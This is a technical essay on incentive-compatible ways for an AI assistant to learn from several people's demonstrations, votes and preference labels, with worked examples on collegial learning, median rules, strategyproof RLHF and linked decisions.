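In the result as Fickinger and colleagues state it, M limits the reward in a single round. But the demonstration and the assistant's later behavior each last T rounds. The reasoning above seems to need a larger β, because a lie in one round of the demonstration can change all T rounds of the assistant's later behavior.

For example, suppose Ruth gets 2 for each day at A, 1 at B and 0 at C, so M is 2. She and her four housemates each control the thermostat for ten days. The assistant counts each person's setting on the last day as a vote, then keeps the winning setting for ten days. As in the earlier five-person vote, two of the others vote for B and two for C, and C wins ties with B. If Ruth sets A every day, C wins and her payoff is 20β. If she switches to B on her last day, B wins and her payoff is 19β + 10. She therefore does better by lying whenever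 β is below 10, although the stated bound only requires β to be above 2.

Over the whole game, she could gain at most TM and lose as little as 1, so the safe condition is β > TM, where TM is 20 here. The original statement is correct if M is the highest total reward over all T rounds. If rewards aren't whole numbers, we also have to measure δ, the gap between the totals of complete demonstrations.

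This condition covers every rule, including badly designed ones. An assistant that looks only at the last day is easy to fool. If it instead counts the setting each person chose most often as their vote, Ruth has to spend six of her ten days at B to change hers. Lying then benefits her only if β is below 10/6, or about 1.7.

The July 2020 paper by Fickinger and colleagues uses this idea in the bandit version of the game, with T rounds of demonstrations per person and one round of assistance. If Ruth picks something other than her favorite in more than a share *s* of her rounds, she loses more than *s*Tδ. She can gain at most the value of her favorite, *R\**. So being dishonest that often is worse than being honest if

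$$T > \frac{R^*}{s\,\delta}$$

With Ruth's usual utilities, *R\**/δ is 3. She will be honest at least 90% of the time if she demonstrates for more than 30 days, and at least half the time if she demonstrates for more than 6. An assistant that takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote needs people to be honest only about half the time, so this kind of vote is strategyproof once people demonstrate for long enough.

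### Three voters and three settings

These bounds are for the worst case. To find out how much a smaller β helps, Fickinger and colleagues analyzed a vote among three people on three options, where the option with the most votes wins and a random draw breaks ties. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Ruth's utilities are *x* for her favorite, *y* for her second choice and *z* for her least favorite.

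If the other two people vote for the same option, it wins whatever Ruth does. If exactly one of them votes for her favorite, she can make it win by voting for it too. She has a reason to lie only if one of them votes for her second choice and the other for her least favorite. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth (*x* + *y* + *z*)/3 = 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes that option win, which is worth *y*.

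| | Honest vote | Vote for second choice | Lying pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1/3 | *y* | *y* > 1/3 |
| β = 1 | *x* + 1/3 | 2*y* | 2*y* > *x* + 1/3 |

With her usual utilities, Ruth does better by lying when β = 0, since lying gives her 0.4 and honesty gives her 1/3. When β = 1, lying gives her 0.8 and honesty gives her 0.93. She is honest whenever β is above 1/3, far below the 3 that the general bound requires. Someone with utilities of (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) would still lie when β = 1, because lying would give them 0.9 and honesty 0.83.

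All the possible combinations of utilities that add up to 1 form a triangle. Fickinger and colleagues find that lying can pay in one third of this triangle when β = 0 and in one ninth when β = 1. We can check this by considering people who give their least favorite option 0. Their second choice is worth between 0 and 1/2. With β = 0, lying pays if it is worth more than 1/3, which is the top third of that range. With β = 1, the condition becomes *y* > 4/9, which is the top ninth. The shares are the same for the whole triangle, because each boundary is a straight line from this edge to the point where all three options are worth 1/3. For any β, the same calculation gives a share of

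$$\frac{1}{3(1 + 2\beta)}$$

This is 1/15 when β = 2 and 1/63 when β = 10. It never reaches zero, because some people are always close enough to indifferent between their top two options.

The July paper gives 1/9 as the share of cases in which people can gain by lying on a ballot but not in a demonstration. By the calculation above, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The 1/9 is probably the share of cases in which people can still gain by lying in a demonstration.

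Even in those cases, lying helps Ruth only if the other two people split their votes between her second choice and her least favorite. If they vote at random, the chance of this is 2/9. Lying would then benefit a randomly chosen person about 7% of the time when β = 0 and about 2.5% when β = 1.

It is less clear that preventing these lies helps the group. Suppose Ruth has her usual utilities, Vera's are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and Omar's are (0, 0.4, 0.6). If everyone votes honestly, the three settings tie, and their total utilities average 1. If Ruth dishonestly votes for B, the compromise, B wins and the total is 1.4. A β of 1 stops her from casting that vote.

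### A simulated demonstrator

Fickinger and colleagues also tested longer demonstrations in their gridworld. The first simulated human was always honest. The second used the solver described in the previous section to choose a demonstration, but the solver now also counted the reward from the demonstration itself, multiplied by β. The second human became honest only when β was above about 100, and total utility then rose significantly.

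The solver weighs the reward from the demonstration against the squared distance from its target, which is in different units, not against what the second human gets from the assistant. A threshold of 100 therefore doesn't mean that honesty requires a hundred times as much demonstration as assistance.

The heating example shows how much difference this can make. Omar wants 6 hours, and the others demonstrate 4 and 2. Suppose he loses 1 for every hour by which the heating differs from his ideal, both on his own day and later. Each extra hour he demonstrates adds β to his loss and moves the average only a third of an hour closer to 6, so he is honest if β is above 1/3. But a solver that minimizes squared distance aims for 12 hours, the demonstration that would bring the average to 6. Starting from 6 hours, exaggeration reduces the squared distance to 12 at a rate of 12 per hour, so the simulated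 Omar is honest only if β is above 12. The gridworld result confirms that a large enough β produces honesty, but it's poor evidence of how large β has to be for a person who cares about what the assistant actually does.

### Honest demonstrations show only favorites

When β is above the bound, Ruth demonstrates A and Omar demonstrates C, whatever B is worth to them. Their demonstrations are guaranteed to be honest, but the assistant learns nothing from them about second choices. It can't tell whether B is the best compromise or the worst option, which is the same situation that led to linear regret. Because the bound holds for every rule, changing the rule wouldn't change what they demonstrate.

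The assistant can learn more when β is smaller. Suppose it chooses B if both people demonstrate B, and otherwise tosses a coin between A and C. Let β be 0.25, and suppose Ruth expects Omar to demonstrate B. If she does too, her payoff is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.45 for demonstrating A. If her utilities were (0.9, 0.1, 0), she would get only 0.125 from B and 0.675 from A. The assistant can therefore learn from her demonstration whether she values the compromise. Once β is above 0.5, she demonstrates A in both cases, so the assistant can't tell them apart. However, the rule isn't strategyproof, since Ruth should demonstrate B only if she expects Omar to do the same.

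When reports cost nothing, the revelation principle lets a designer consider only rules under which people report honestly, because these can achieve anything that other rules can. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) gives conditions under which a designer can still fix in advance what each kind of person should signal when signaling is costly, without giving up any achievable result. When such conditions fail, insisting that everyone demonstrate their favorite may rule out better results.

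### Getting a full ranking by refusing repeats

To learn more than favorites, Fickinger and colleagues let the assistant control whether people get what they choose. In their algorithm, it works through M rounds, where M now stands for the number of options:

1. In each round, every person in turn chooses an option.
2. If she hasn't chosen it before, the assistant carries it out, so she gets the reward. The option also earns 1/*t* points, where *t* is the number of the round. If she has chosen it before, nothing happens.
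3. At the end of each round, the assistant stops with probability $1 - 2^{-1/M}$ and picks a final option completely at random.
4. If it gets through all M rounds, it picks the final option by a lottery in which each option's chance is proportional to its points.

People prefer to get rewards sooner, so Ruth should choose her favorite first, her second choice next, and so on. An option then gets 1 point from each person who ranks it first, 1/2 from each who ranks it second, and 1/3 from each who ranks it third. The chance of getting through all the rounds is exactly one half, whatever the number of options.

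In the original thermostat example, Ruth chooses A, B and C in that order, and Omar chooses them in the reverse order. A and C each get 1 + 1/3 points, and B gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The lottery therefore picks A and C with probability 4/11 each and B with probability 3/11. Including the random stops, the expected total utility is about 0.66. This is slightly less than the 0.67 from picking a setting at random, because B, the best setting, has the fewest points.

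The algorithm's advantage is its worst-case guarantee. Fickinger and colleagues prove that its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total utility to the total utility it achieves, grows no faster than √(M log M). The argument comes from *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015), which studies the same lottery with ordinary ranked ballots. If someone ranks an option in place *k*, it is worth at most 1/*k* to her, because the *k* − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and her utilities add up to 1. An option's total utility is therefore never higher than its points.

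Consider the option with the highest total utility. If it has many points, the lottery is reasonably likely to pick it. If it has few points, its total utility is low too, so a random choice does not lose much by comparison. With N people, the dividing line between "many" and "few" is $N\sqrt{(\ln M + 1)/M}$ points, and in both cases the ratio is at most

$$2\sqrt{M(\ln M + 1)}$$

For 100 options, this limit is about 47, so the algorithm might deliver only a forty-seventh of the best possible total. Picking an option at random guarantees a ratio of at most M, the number of options. The formula improves on that only when there are at least 15 options, so it isn't useful for a thermostat with three settings.

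The guarantee also depends on the convention that each person's utilities add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues point out that if one person could have arbitrarily more at stake than the others, no rule that uses only rankings could guarantee a ratio better than about M. If we instead scale each person's utilities to between 0 and 1, the limit for this lottery grows faster, roughly as M^(2/3) (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022, *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*).

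### A loophole, and a simpler version

Under the algorithm as Fickinger and colleagues wrote it, people can gain by leaving their rankings incomplete. In the third round, Ruth has only C left to rank. If she chooses it, she gets a reward of 0 and C gets another 1/3 point. If she chooses A again, her reward is still 0, but C doesn't get the 1/3 point. The final lottery then picks A with a probability of 40%, B with 30% and C with 30%, which is worth 0.36 to her instead of 0.33. Someone who cares only about A should choose it again in every round after the first.

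The assistant can close this loophole by splitting a person's unassigned points equally among the options she hasn't chosen. C would then get its 1/3 point from Ruth anyway.

The assistant could also just ask people for rankings. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) uses the same lottery in a simpler form. The assistant draws one person at random and picks an option from that person's ranking, with probability proportional to 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Ruth's ranking matters only if the assistant draws her, and the options she ranks higher are then more likely to be picked, so she should rank honestly. This is one of the lotteries over unilateral rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. It works when β is zero, and nobody has to live through their least favorite option to reveal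 their preferences.

Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can have a distortion below order √(M log M). Ebadian and colleagues found a rule with a distortion of order √M, which is the lowest possible from rankings when people are honest. Requiring strategyproofness therefore adds little distortion, and most of the loss comes from knowing only rankings. Demonstrations don't improve on the guarantee that a ballot provides, so the collegial version of the algorithm is hard to recommend.

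Honest answers about intensity would be much more valuable. In another of Bhaskar and colleagues' methods, the assistant asks each person one yes-or-no question, whether a given option is worth more to her than a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who values the option at 0.4 says yes with probability 0.4, so the share of yes answers estimates the option's average utility. With enough people, the assistant gets close to the best possible total utility. But people can gain by answering falsely, and a high β doesn't prevent this because it applies to people's actions, not their answers.

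### When the assistant does most of the work

If all days count equally, Ruth would have to control the thermostat for more than three years to get β above 3 before a year of assistance. When people want an assistant because it will take over most of the work, β is low almost by definition. People are most tempted to mislead the assistant when β is low, which is also when a successful lie affects the most decisions.

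Impatience helps somewhat, though the wait for the assistant is still long. Suppose Ruth values each day 1% less than the day before, and the assistant will run the thermostat forever. All its future work is then worth only as much to her as a limited number of days now. If she has to pick one setting and keep it throughout her demonstration, the first 138 days matter more than three times as much to her as all the days after them.

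Recommender systems are an example of a low β. Watching a video takes time, so the choice matters to the viewer, but it can also affect hundreds of later recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested in an online lab experiment whether users are strategic, meaning that they have a belief about how the algorithm uses their behavior and change what they do to get better recommendations later. It concludes that users do adapt in this way.

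Collegial learning also assumes that people want from the assistant what they want from their own actions, since the same reward function $R_i$ appears in both terms of the payoff. This is plausible for a thermostat, where A feels the same no matter who sets it, but less so for cooking. If Omar makes plain pasta every night because he is tired after work, a high β ensures that he demonstrates plain pasta, even if he would rather the assistant made something better.

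The same problem affects what Fickinger and colleagues say about Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned abuse from its users. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because posting profanity there has consequences. Those consequences would probably have prevented the profanity, but fear of an employer discourages people from saying certain things whether or not they are sincere. Users would also have withheld sincere but unpopular opinions, and Tay would have learned what people consider safe to write at work.

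## Honest reporting without payments in a single decision

When an assistant does most of the work, people lose little by giving a misleading demonstration, so the rule that combines their reports has to give them a reason to be honest. For a choice along a line, such as a temperature, taking the median of the reports can do this.

Suppose five people share a room. Ruth's ideal temperature is 17°C, Vera's is 19, Leo's is 20, Nina's is 21 and Omar's is 23. Both the average and the median (the middle value) are 20. If the assistant sets the room to the average of their reports, Omar can get 23°C by claiming to want 38, as in the earlier heating example. If it uses the median, he can't make the room warmer by lying. Any claim above 20 leaves the room at 20, and a claim below 20 makes it colder. For example, if he says 18, the median falls to 19. The same is true for Nina. Ruth and Vera, who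 want the room colder, can't lower the temperature by lying, and Leo already has his ideal, so nobody gains by lying.

This works if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has an ideal setting and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences needn't be symmetric, so Omar may mind cold more than heat, and it doesn't matter how strongly anyone feels.

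*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) studies rules that ask people with such preferences only for their ideals. If a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and always gives a Pareto-optimal result, it must take the median of the N reports and N − 1 "phantom" votes, which the designer chooses in advance. With five people there are four phantoms. Two very low and two very high phantoms cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Four phantoms at 19 degrees keep the room at 19 unless all five people want it warmer or all five want it colder.

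With two people there is one phantom, which is enough to settle Ruth and Omar's original dispute over the thermostat. The settings A, B and C lie along a line, so the assistant can place the phantom at B and take the median of the phantom and the two reported favorites, A and C. It picks B, the setting with the highest total utility, and neither person can do better by lying. But it also picks B when their utilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9), even though B's total is then 0.2 and A's is 0.9.

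Taking the median is also equivalent to holding a series of majority votes. Of the five people in the room, four want at least 19 degrees, three want at least 20 and two want at least 21. The highest temperature with majority support is 20.

### More than one dimension

An assistant usually has to choose more than one number. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to several dimensions for people with separable preferences, meaning that how a person ranks the settings of one feature doesn't depend on the others. The assistant can then take a separate median for each feature, as long as it can combine any setting of one feature with any setting of the others.

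A limit on the total breaks this. Suppose a boiler has to provide exactly 12 hours of heating, divided among three bedrooms.

| | Ruth's room | Omar's room | Vera's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Omar wants | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Vera wants | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The medians add up to only 4 hours. If the assistant triples them to reach 12, Ruth's and Omar's rooms get 6 hours each. But if Ruth claims to want all 12 hours in her own room, the medians become 2, 0 and 0, and scaling them up gives her room all 12, which is much closer to what she wants. Her lie lowers the median for Omar's room, and because the total is fixed, the hours his room loses go to hers.

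Without the fixed total, nobody could gain by lying, but the result could still be bad for everyone. If each person wanted 12 hours of heating in their own room and none in the others, every median would be zero and the whole home would be cold, even though all three might prefer 4 hours in each room.

### Labelers who steer a chatbot

When a company trains a chatbot on comparisons between answers, the people who make the comparisons, called labelers, can similarly try to steer the chatbot toward their own preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that existing training methods let labelers benefit from doing this, including methods designed for labelers who disagree.

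In the paper's model, a labeler's utility is again a weighted sum of an answer's features. A strategic labeler picks false weights and labels every pair of answers as if those weights were hers. The paper's simplest example has two labelers and two possible answers. Here Ruth cares only about detail and Omar only about warmth, each with a weight of 1.

| | Ruth | Omar | True total | Total the method sees if Ruth lies |
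|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a*: detail 0.5, warmth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer *b*: detail 0.75, warmth 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A method that estimates each person's weights and maximizes the total chooses *a* if Ruth and Omar both label honestly. But Ruth can label as if her weights were 1 for detail and −1 for warmth. The method then estimates that *a* is worth nothing to her and chooses *b*. Ruth's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Omar's falls from 0.5 to 0.

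The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, the method that protects the worst-off group of raters. Suppose Omar puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature, so *a* is worth 0.5 to him and *b* is worth 0.375. With honest labels, the lower of the two utilities is 0.5 for *a* and 0.375 for *b*, so the method chooses *a*. After Ruth's lie, her estimated utility from *a* is 0, so the method chooses *b*.

A single labeler can also ruin the outcome for a large group. Suppose ten labelers each put a weight of 0.1 on detail, and Ruth puts a weight of 1 on warmth. The first answer scores 0.9999 on detail. The second scores 0.01 on warmth and 0.99995 on rhyme, which nobody cares about. The true totals are 0.9999 for the first answer and 0.01 for the second. If Ruth claims that she cares only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, the second answer wins by 0.99995 to 0.9999. Ruth gains 0.01, and the other ten labelers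 together lose 0.9999.

This second lie works only because Ruth can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. It would fail if the method first scaled everyone's list of weights to the same length. The first lie would still work, because the method's totals after scaling would be 0.5 for *a* and 0.53 for *b*.

### A limit on every strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* labelers achieves only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of ten labelers has a favorite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to each of them. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, compared with 1 for each favorite. Their proof uses Gibbard's theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must choose at random among rules under which either one person decides or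 the result is one of two fixed answers. A labeler who is free to decide picks her own favorite. If there are many possible answers, two fixed ones will rarely include the compromise.

The method could instead pick at random between the top two answers of whichever labeler it draws. This is still strategyproof and would find this compromise half the time. But it wouldn't help if each labeler had a hundred private favorites that they slightly preferred to the compromise.

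The limit can't be any lower if no answer has negative utility for anyone. When the assistant picks one of the *k* labelers at random and chooses the answer she likes best, each labeler has a 1/*k* chance of getting at least as much utility as the best compromise would give them.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Despite this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof and, under further assumptions, close to optimal for large groups. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable. The method has five steps:

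1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the labeler makes more comparisons.
3. Take one list of weights from each region and compute the median for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, which gives a set of medians 𝒞.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of the medians in 𝒞.
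5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In symbols, the chosen policy is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\theta \cdot \phi(s, \pi(s))\right]$$

where *s* is a prompt and φ lists the features of the policy's answer. Taking the lowest reward is the pessimistic part. It steers the method away from policies that look good only because the data says little about them.

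To see why a median helps, suppose the method knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Ruth's are 1 for detail and −0.2 for warmth, Vera's are 0.3 and 0.4, and Omar's are −0.5 and 1. The medians are 0.3 for detail and 0.4 for warmth. If the model can raise or lower each feature independently, the best policy for these medians raises both as far as possible. Ruth wants less warmth, but she can't make the warmth median negative whatever she reports, because Vera's and Omar's weights are both positive. If the method used averages, she could make the warmth average negative by reporting −2.

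Only the sign of each median matters here, so with exact weights and an odd number of labelers, the procedure amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature.

The argument assumes that the features the model can deliver form a box. They don't if *a* and *b* from the earlier example are the only possible answers, and a person can then gain by lying. Suppose the weights are (1, 0.4) for Ruth, (0.5, 1) for Omar and (0.6, 0.1) for Vera. The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so *a* scores 0.5 and *b* scores 0.45. Ruth prefers *b*, and if she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0.1 and *b* wins, 0.45 to 0.35.

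The box assumption also lets the method avoid the 1/*k* limit. The proof of that limit treats each answer as a separate feature, and the model must divide a total probability of 1 among them, just as the boiler must divide its 12 hours. The set of real answers probably isn't a box either, since a chatbot can't make an answer both very short and very detailed.

### What the method guarantees

Labels are noisy, so the method never knows the weights exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, what labeler *i* can gain by lying is at most

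$$c \, \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *c* is a constant, *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The factor κᵢ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the model could adopt. It has to cover every policy because a lie could lead to any of them. The labeler can't change κᵢ by lying, since it depends only on which answers she compares.

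People may still be tempted to exaggerate preferences they really have. Suppose Ruth likes warmth slightly, but her honest labels don't rule out that she dislikes it. Because the method is pessimistic, it may then reduce warmth. Ruth could prevent this by labeling as if she liked warmth more. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee.

That guarantee limits how far average welfare falls below the best possible. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

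$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

with the second term multiplied by another measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second grows with it. If the number of labelers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. This is true even if all the labelers want the same thing, because the method estimates each person's weights separately.

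These requirements are hard to meet. Wojtowicz and colleagues' chatbot data has 2,387 annotators, 15 features and an average of 57 comparisons per annotator. For this data, *k*√(*d*/*n*) is more than 1,000, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

The first term has a more basic problem. It is supposed to account for the difference between the median and the average, but the proof assumes only that people's weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, which isn't enough. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of −0.1 on warmth and 40% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so more warmth would raise total utility, but the median is −0.1, so the method reduces warmth. Adding more labelers from the same population doesn't help. The method approaches the best policy only if the median and the average have the same sign for each feature, as they do when opinions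 are spread symmetrically.

### Voting on each pair of answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside estimation and assume people report their weights directly. In query-by-query voting, the separate vote on each pair of options mentioned earlier, the assistant works out from these weights which option each person prefers in each pair, then uses only those votes.

This is strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum over all the pairs of options the model will choose between, and she controls only her own vote in each pair. If an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it, she can't do better than to vote for the option she prefers. Reporting her true weights casts all of these votes correctly, and tripling those weights wouldn't change any of them.

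The designer can still choose how the votes determine the answer. Under majority vote, the model always gives the more popular answer. The model could instead follow the vote shares, so that if 70% of people prefer the first answer, it gives that answer 70% of the time. This is equivalent to picking a random person for each query and giving the answer they prefer. On average, it is also equivalent to picking one random person at the start and always giving the answers they prefer, which is called a random dictatorship.

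A company could run a chatbot as a random dictatorship without holding a lottery or training a model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average result for everyone, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes, because language models already choose their answers with some randomness.

The drawback is that votes don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose the first answer is worth 10 to Ruth and nothing to nine other people, while the second is worth 1 to each of the nine and nothing to Ruth. The totals are 10 and 9. A random dictatorship picks the first answer 10% of the time, for an average total of 9.1, compared with 9.5 for a coin toss.

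Whether this is a bad result depends on the baseline. The random dictatorship's 9.1 is 91% of the best total. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure welfare as the gain over a coin toss, and on that scale the best answer scores 0.5 and the random dictatorship scores −0.4. This is why they find no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do, even though it guarantees 1/*k* of the best total when utilities start at zero.

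They calculated the loss for four collections of real choices, as a share of the largest possible gain over coin tosses.

| Choices about | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree about which features are good but differ in how much weight they give them. In the other two datasets, they often disagree about whether a feature is good or bad.

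The trolley figure is the least reliable. The estimated weights predicted only about 60% of people's other choices there, compared with 88% for kidneys and 50% for a coin toss. In all four cases, some of the loss probably also comes from sometimes following the minority's vote. Majority votes on each pair would avoid that and are just as strategyproof, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not calculate their losses. In the example with Ruth and the nine others, majority votes would do even worse than a random dictatorship.

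### When pooled feedback is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback becomes strategyproof as the noise in the labels disappears. This need not contradict the finding that existing methods are open to manipulation. The manipulable methods in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples estimate each person's weights and then combine them, so how strong a preference seems affects the result. The ordinary method makes a single fit to the pooled labels, ignoring who gave which one. For each pair of answers, only the share of labels each answer receives matters, so the method is a form of query-by-query voting.

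Ruth's lie about warmth shows the difference. Her true weights and her false ones both rank *b* above *a*, so without noise her label is the same and the lie changes nothing. Omar labels *a* as better, and the model gives each answer half the time.

When labelers choose noisily, the strength of their preferences matters again. In the usual model of noisy choice, Ruth picks *b* over *a* only 56% of the time, because *b* is worth 0.25 more to her. Omar picks *b* 38% of the time. If they label equally often, the trained model gives answer *b* 47% of the time. If Ruth labels as if all her weights were ten times as large, she picks *b* 92% of the time, and the model gives it 65% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler always gains by exaggerating further.

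This is mild dishonesty, since Ruth still chooses the answer she prefers, only more consistently than her feelings would lead her to. If everyone did the same, the noise would disappear and the result would again be a vote, with no information about how strongly people feel.

The result also requires the model to face the same mix of pairs in use as in training, and to keep choosing between two answers with the probabilities it learned. If the company instead has it pick the highest-scoring of many answers, pooling labels can again amount to using the Borda rule, which gives people an incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that choose the option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, if one exists. Such rules still aren't strategyproof in general.

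Each person's share of the labels also has to stay fixed. The theorem doesn't prevent Ruth from submitting a thousand extra labels, much as users flooded Tay with messages.

### Honesty or intensity

In the example with answers *a* and *b*, a method that uses the strength of people's preferences achieves a total of 1 if both people are honest. If Ruth lies, the total falls to 0.75. A vote that picks each answer half the time achieves 0.875, whether or not she is tempted to lie. Omar could respond to Ruth's lie by claiming to dislike detail as much as he likes warmth. The two answers would then tie, and a coin toss would give 0.875 again. So the designer loses nothing by ignoring the strength of preferences if people would have lied about it anyway.

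The designer loses a lot by using a random dictatorship if people would have been honest anyway and their stakes are very unequal. For example, Ruth might need a detailed answer for a medical decision, while nine others find it slightly tedious. The random dictatorship's losses of 16% to 42% in the four data sets are relative to a method that knows everyone's estimated preferences, so they don't show what would happen if people lied to that method.

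Paid annotators who will never use the model have little reason to lie about their preferences, so a company can reasonably take into account how strong they say those preferences are. Housemates who will live with an assistant's decisions have much more reason to exaggerate, so a vote or a median is safer for them. To use the strength of preferences without encouraging exaggeration, the assistant has to make people give something up when they claim a strong preference. If there are no payments and only one decision, all they can give up is some of their chance of getting another outcome they want.

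## Honest reporting when the assistant serves the same people repeatedly

An assistant that serves the same people every day can make them give something up when they make a strong claim, without charging them money. If Ruth insists on getting her way today, she can lose the right to insist on some later day, so she has to decide whether today matters more to her than the days ahead.

### Three claims in ten evenings

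Ruth and Omar share a flat. Every evening the assistant chooses between a quiet night, which Ruth always wants, and having friends over, which Omar always wants. Getting their way is worth 1 to either of them on an ordinary evening and 3 on an important one. Each evening has a 30% chance of being important to Ruth and an independent 30% chance of being important to Omar. If only one of them claims that the evening is important, that person gets their way. Otherwise the assistant tosses a coin.

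If both were always honest, each would get 10.1 on average over ten evenings. But a claim can only help the person who makes it, so both will claim that every evening is important. The coin then decides every time, and each gets 8.

Now suppose the assistant allows each of them 3 claims in ten evenings, and they know in advance which evenings are important. A claim raises Ruth's chance of getting her way from 50% to 100% if Omar makes no claim that evening, and from 0% to 50% if he does. The gain is 50 percentage points either way, so a claim is worth 1.5 to her on an important evening and 0.5 on an ordinary one. Whatever Omar does, she should use her claims on important evenings first.

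The limit still leads to some false reports, because Ruth has exactly three important evenings only about 27% of the time. If she has four, she must report one as ordinary, and if she has two, she will use her third claim on an ordinary evening. As a result, each person gets about 9.5, which is 73% of the possible gain over coin tosses. With 30 claims in 100 evenings, the share of evenings that are important varies less, and each person gets 91% of the possible gain.

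### The linking mechanism

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that this works for almost any kind of decision. Their mechanism links K decisions of the same kind:

1. The designer picks the rule that the assistant would use if it knew everyone's preferences. The rule must be Pareto-optimal on average, before people learn what they will want.
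2. Each person reports a utility function for every decision. Someone who has a certain utility function 30% of the time must report it in 30% of the decisions.
3. The assistant applies the rule to each decision as if the reports were true.

There is an equilibrium in which people lie only as often as these quotas force them to. If Ruth could gain by swapping two reports, calling an important evening ordinary and an ordinary one important, Omar would still face the same mix of reports from her, so he would be no worse off on average. A rule with the swap built in would then be better for Ruth and no worse for Omar, which is impossible if the original rule was Pareto-optimal.

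The share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. In the flat, it is 11% of evenings when K is 10 and about 4% when K is 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein also prove that, as K grows, every equilibrium gives people close to what they would get if everyone were honest. Someone who is as honest as the quotas allow gets close to that even if the others behave differently. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened the original bound on the number of lies, but the share of lies still goes to zero as K grows.

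The theorem has demanding assumptions. The designer must know how often each person has each kind of preference. Preferences must be independent across decisions and across people, which isn't true if a week of illness makes every evening important to Ruth. When decisions come one after another, people must also be patient, because someone who cares little about next month has little reason to save claims for later.

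The mechanism doesn't determine how to compare Ruth's gains with Omar's either. The proof works for any Pareto-optimal rule, including one that gives Ruth twice Omar's weight. The assistant in the flat has already chosen equal weights by treating their important evenings as equal.

### What people do with a limited number of claims

Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?*, tested the mechanism on pairs of participants who always disagreed about a project. Getting their way was worth 30 or 60 pence to each participant, with equal probability, and only that participant knew which. Each played 40 rounds with changing partners. Without a limit, participants who had a weak preference admitted it 7% of the time. When they could claim a strong preference at most 20 times, this rose to 86%. Efficiency rose from 52% to 87%, on a scale where constant exaggeration gives 50%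 and complete honesty gives 100%.

Keeping the same two people together for all 40 rounds barely helped when there was no limit on claims. They admitted weak preferences 12% of the time. They could see each other's claims but not whether these were true, and they had not agreed on how many were too many. An assistant can solve this problem by announcing and enforcing a limit.

The limit worked less well near the end. Some participants ran out of claims and had to report strong preferences as weak. Others had saved too many and could use them even on weak preferences. Once Ruth has as many claims as evenings left, she should claim that every remaining evening is important, since unused claims will be worthless.

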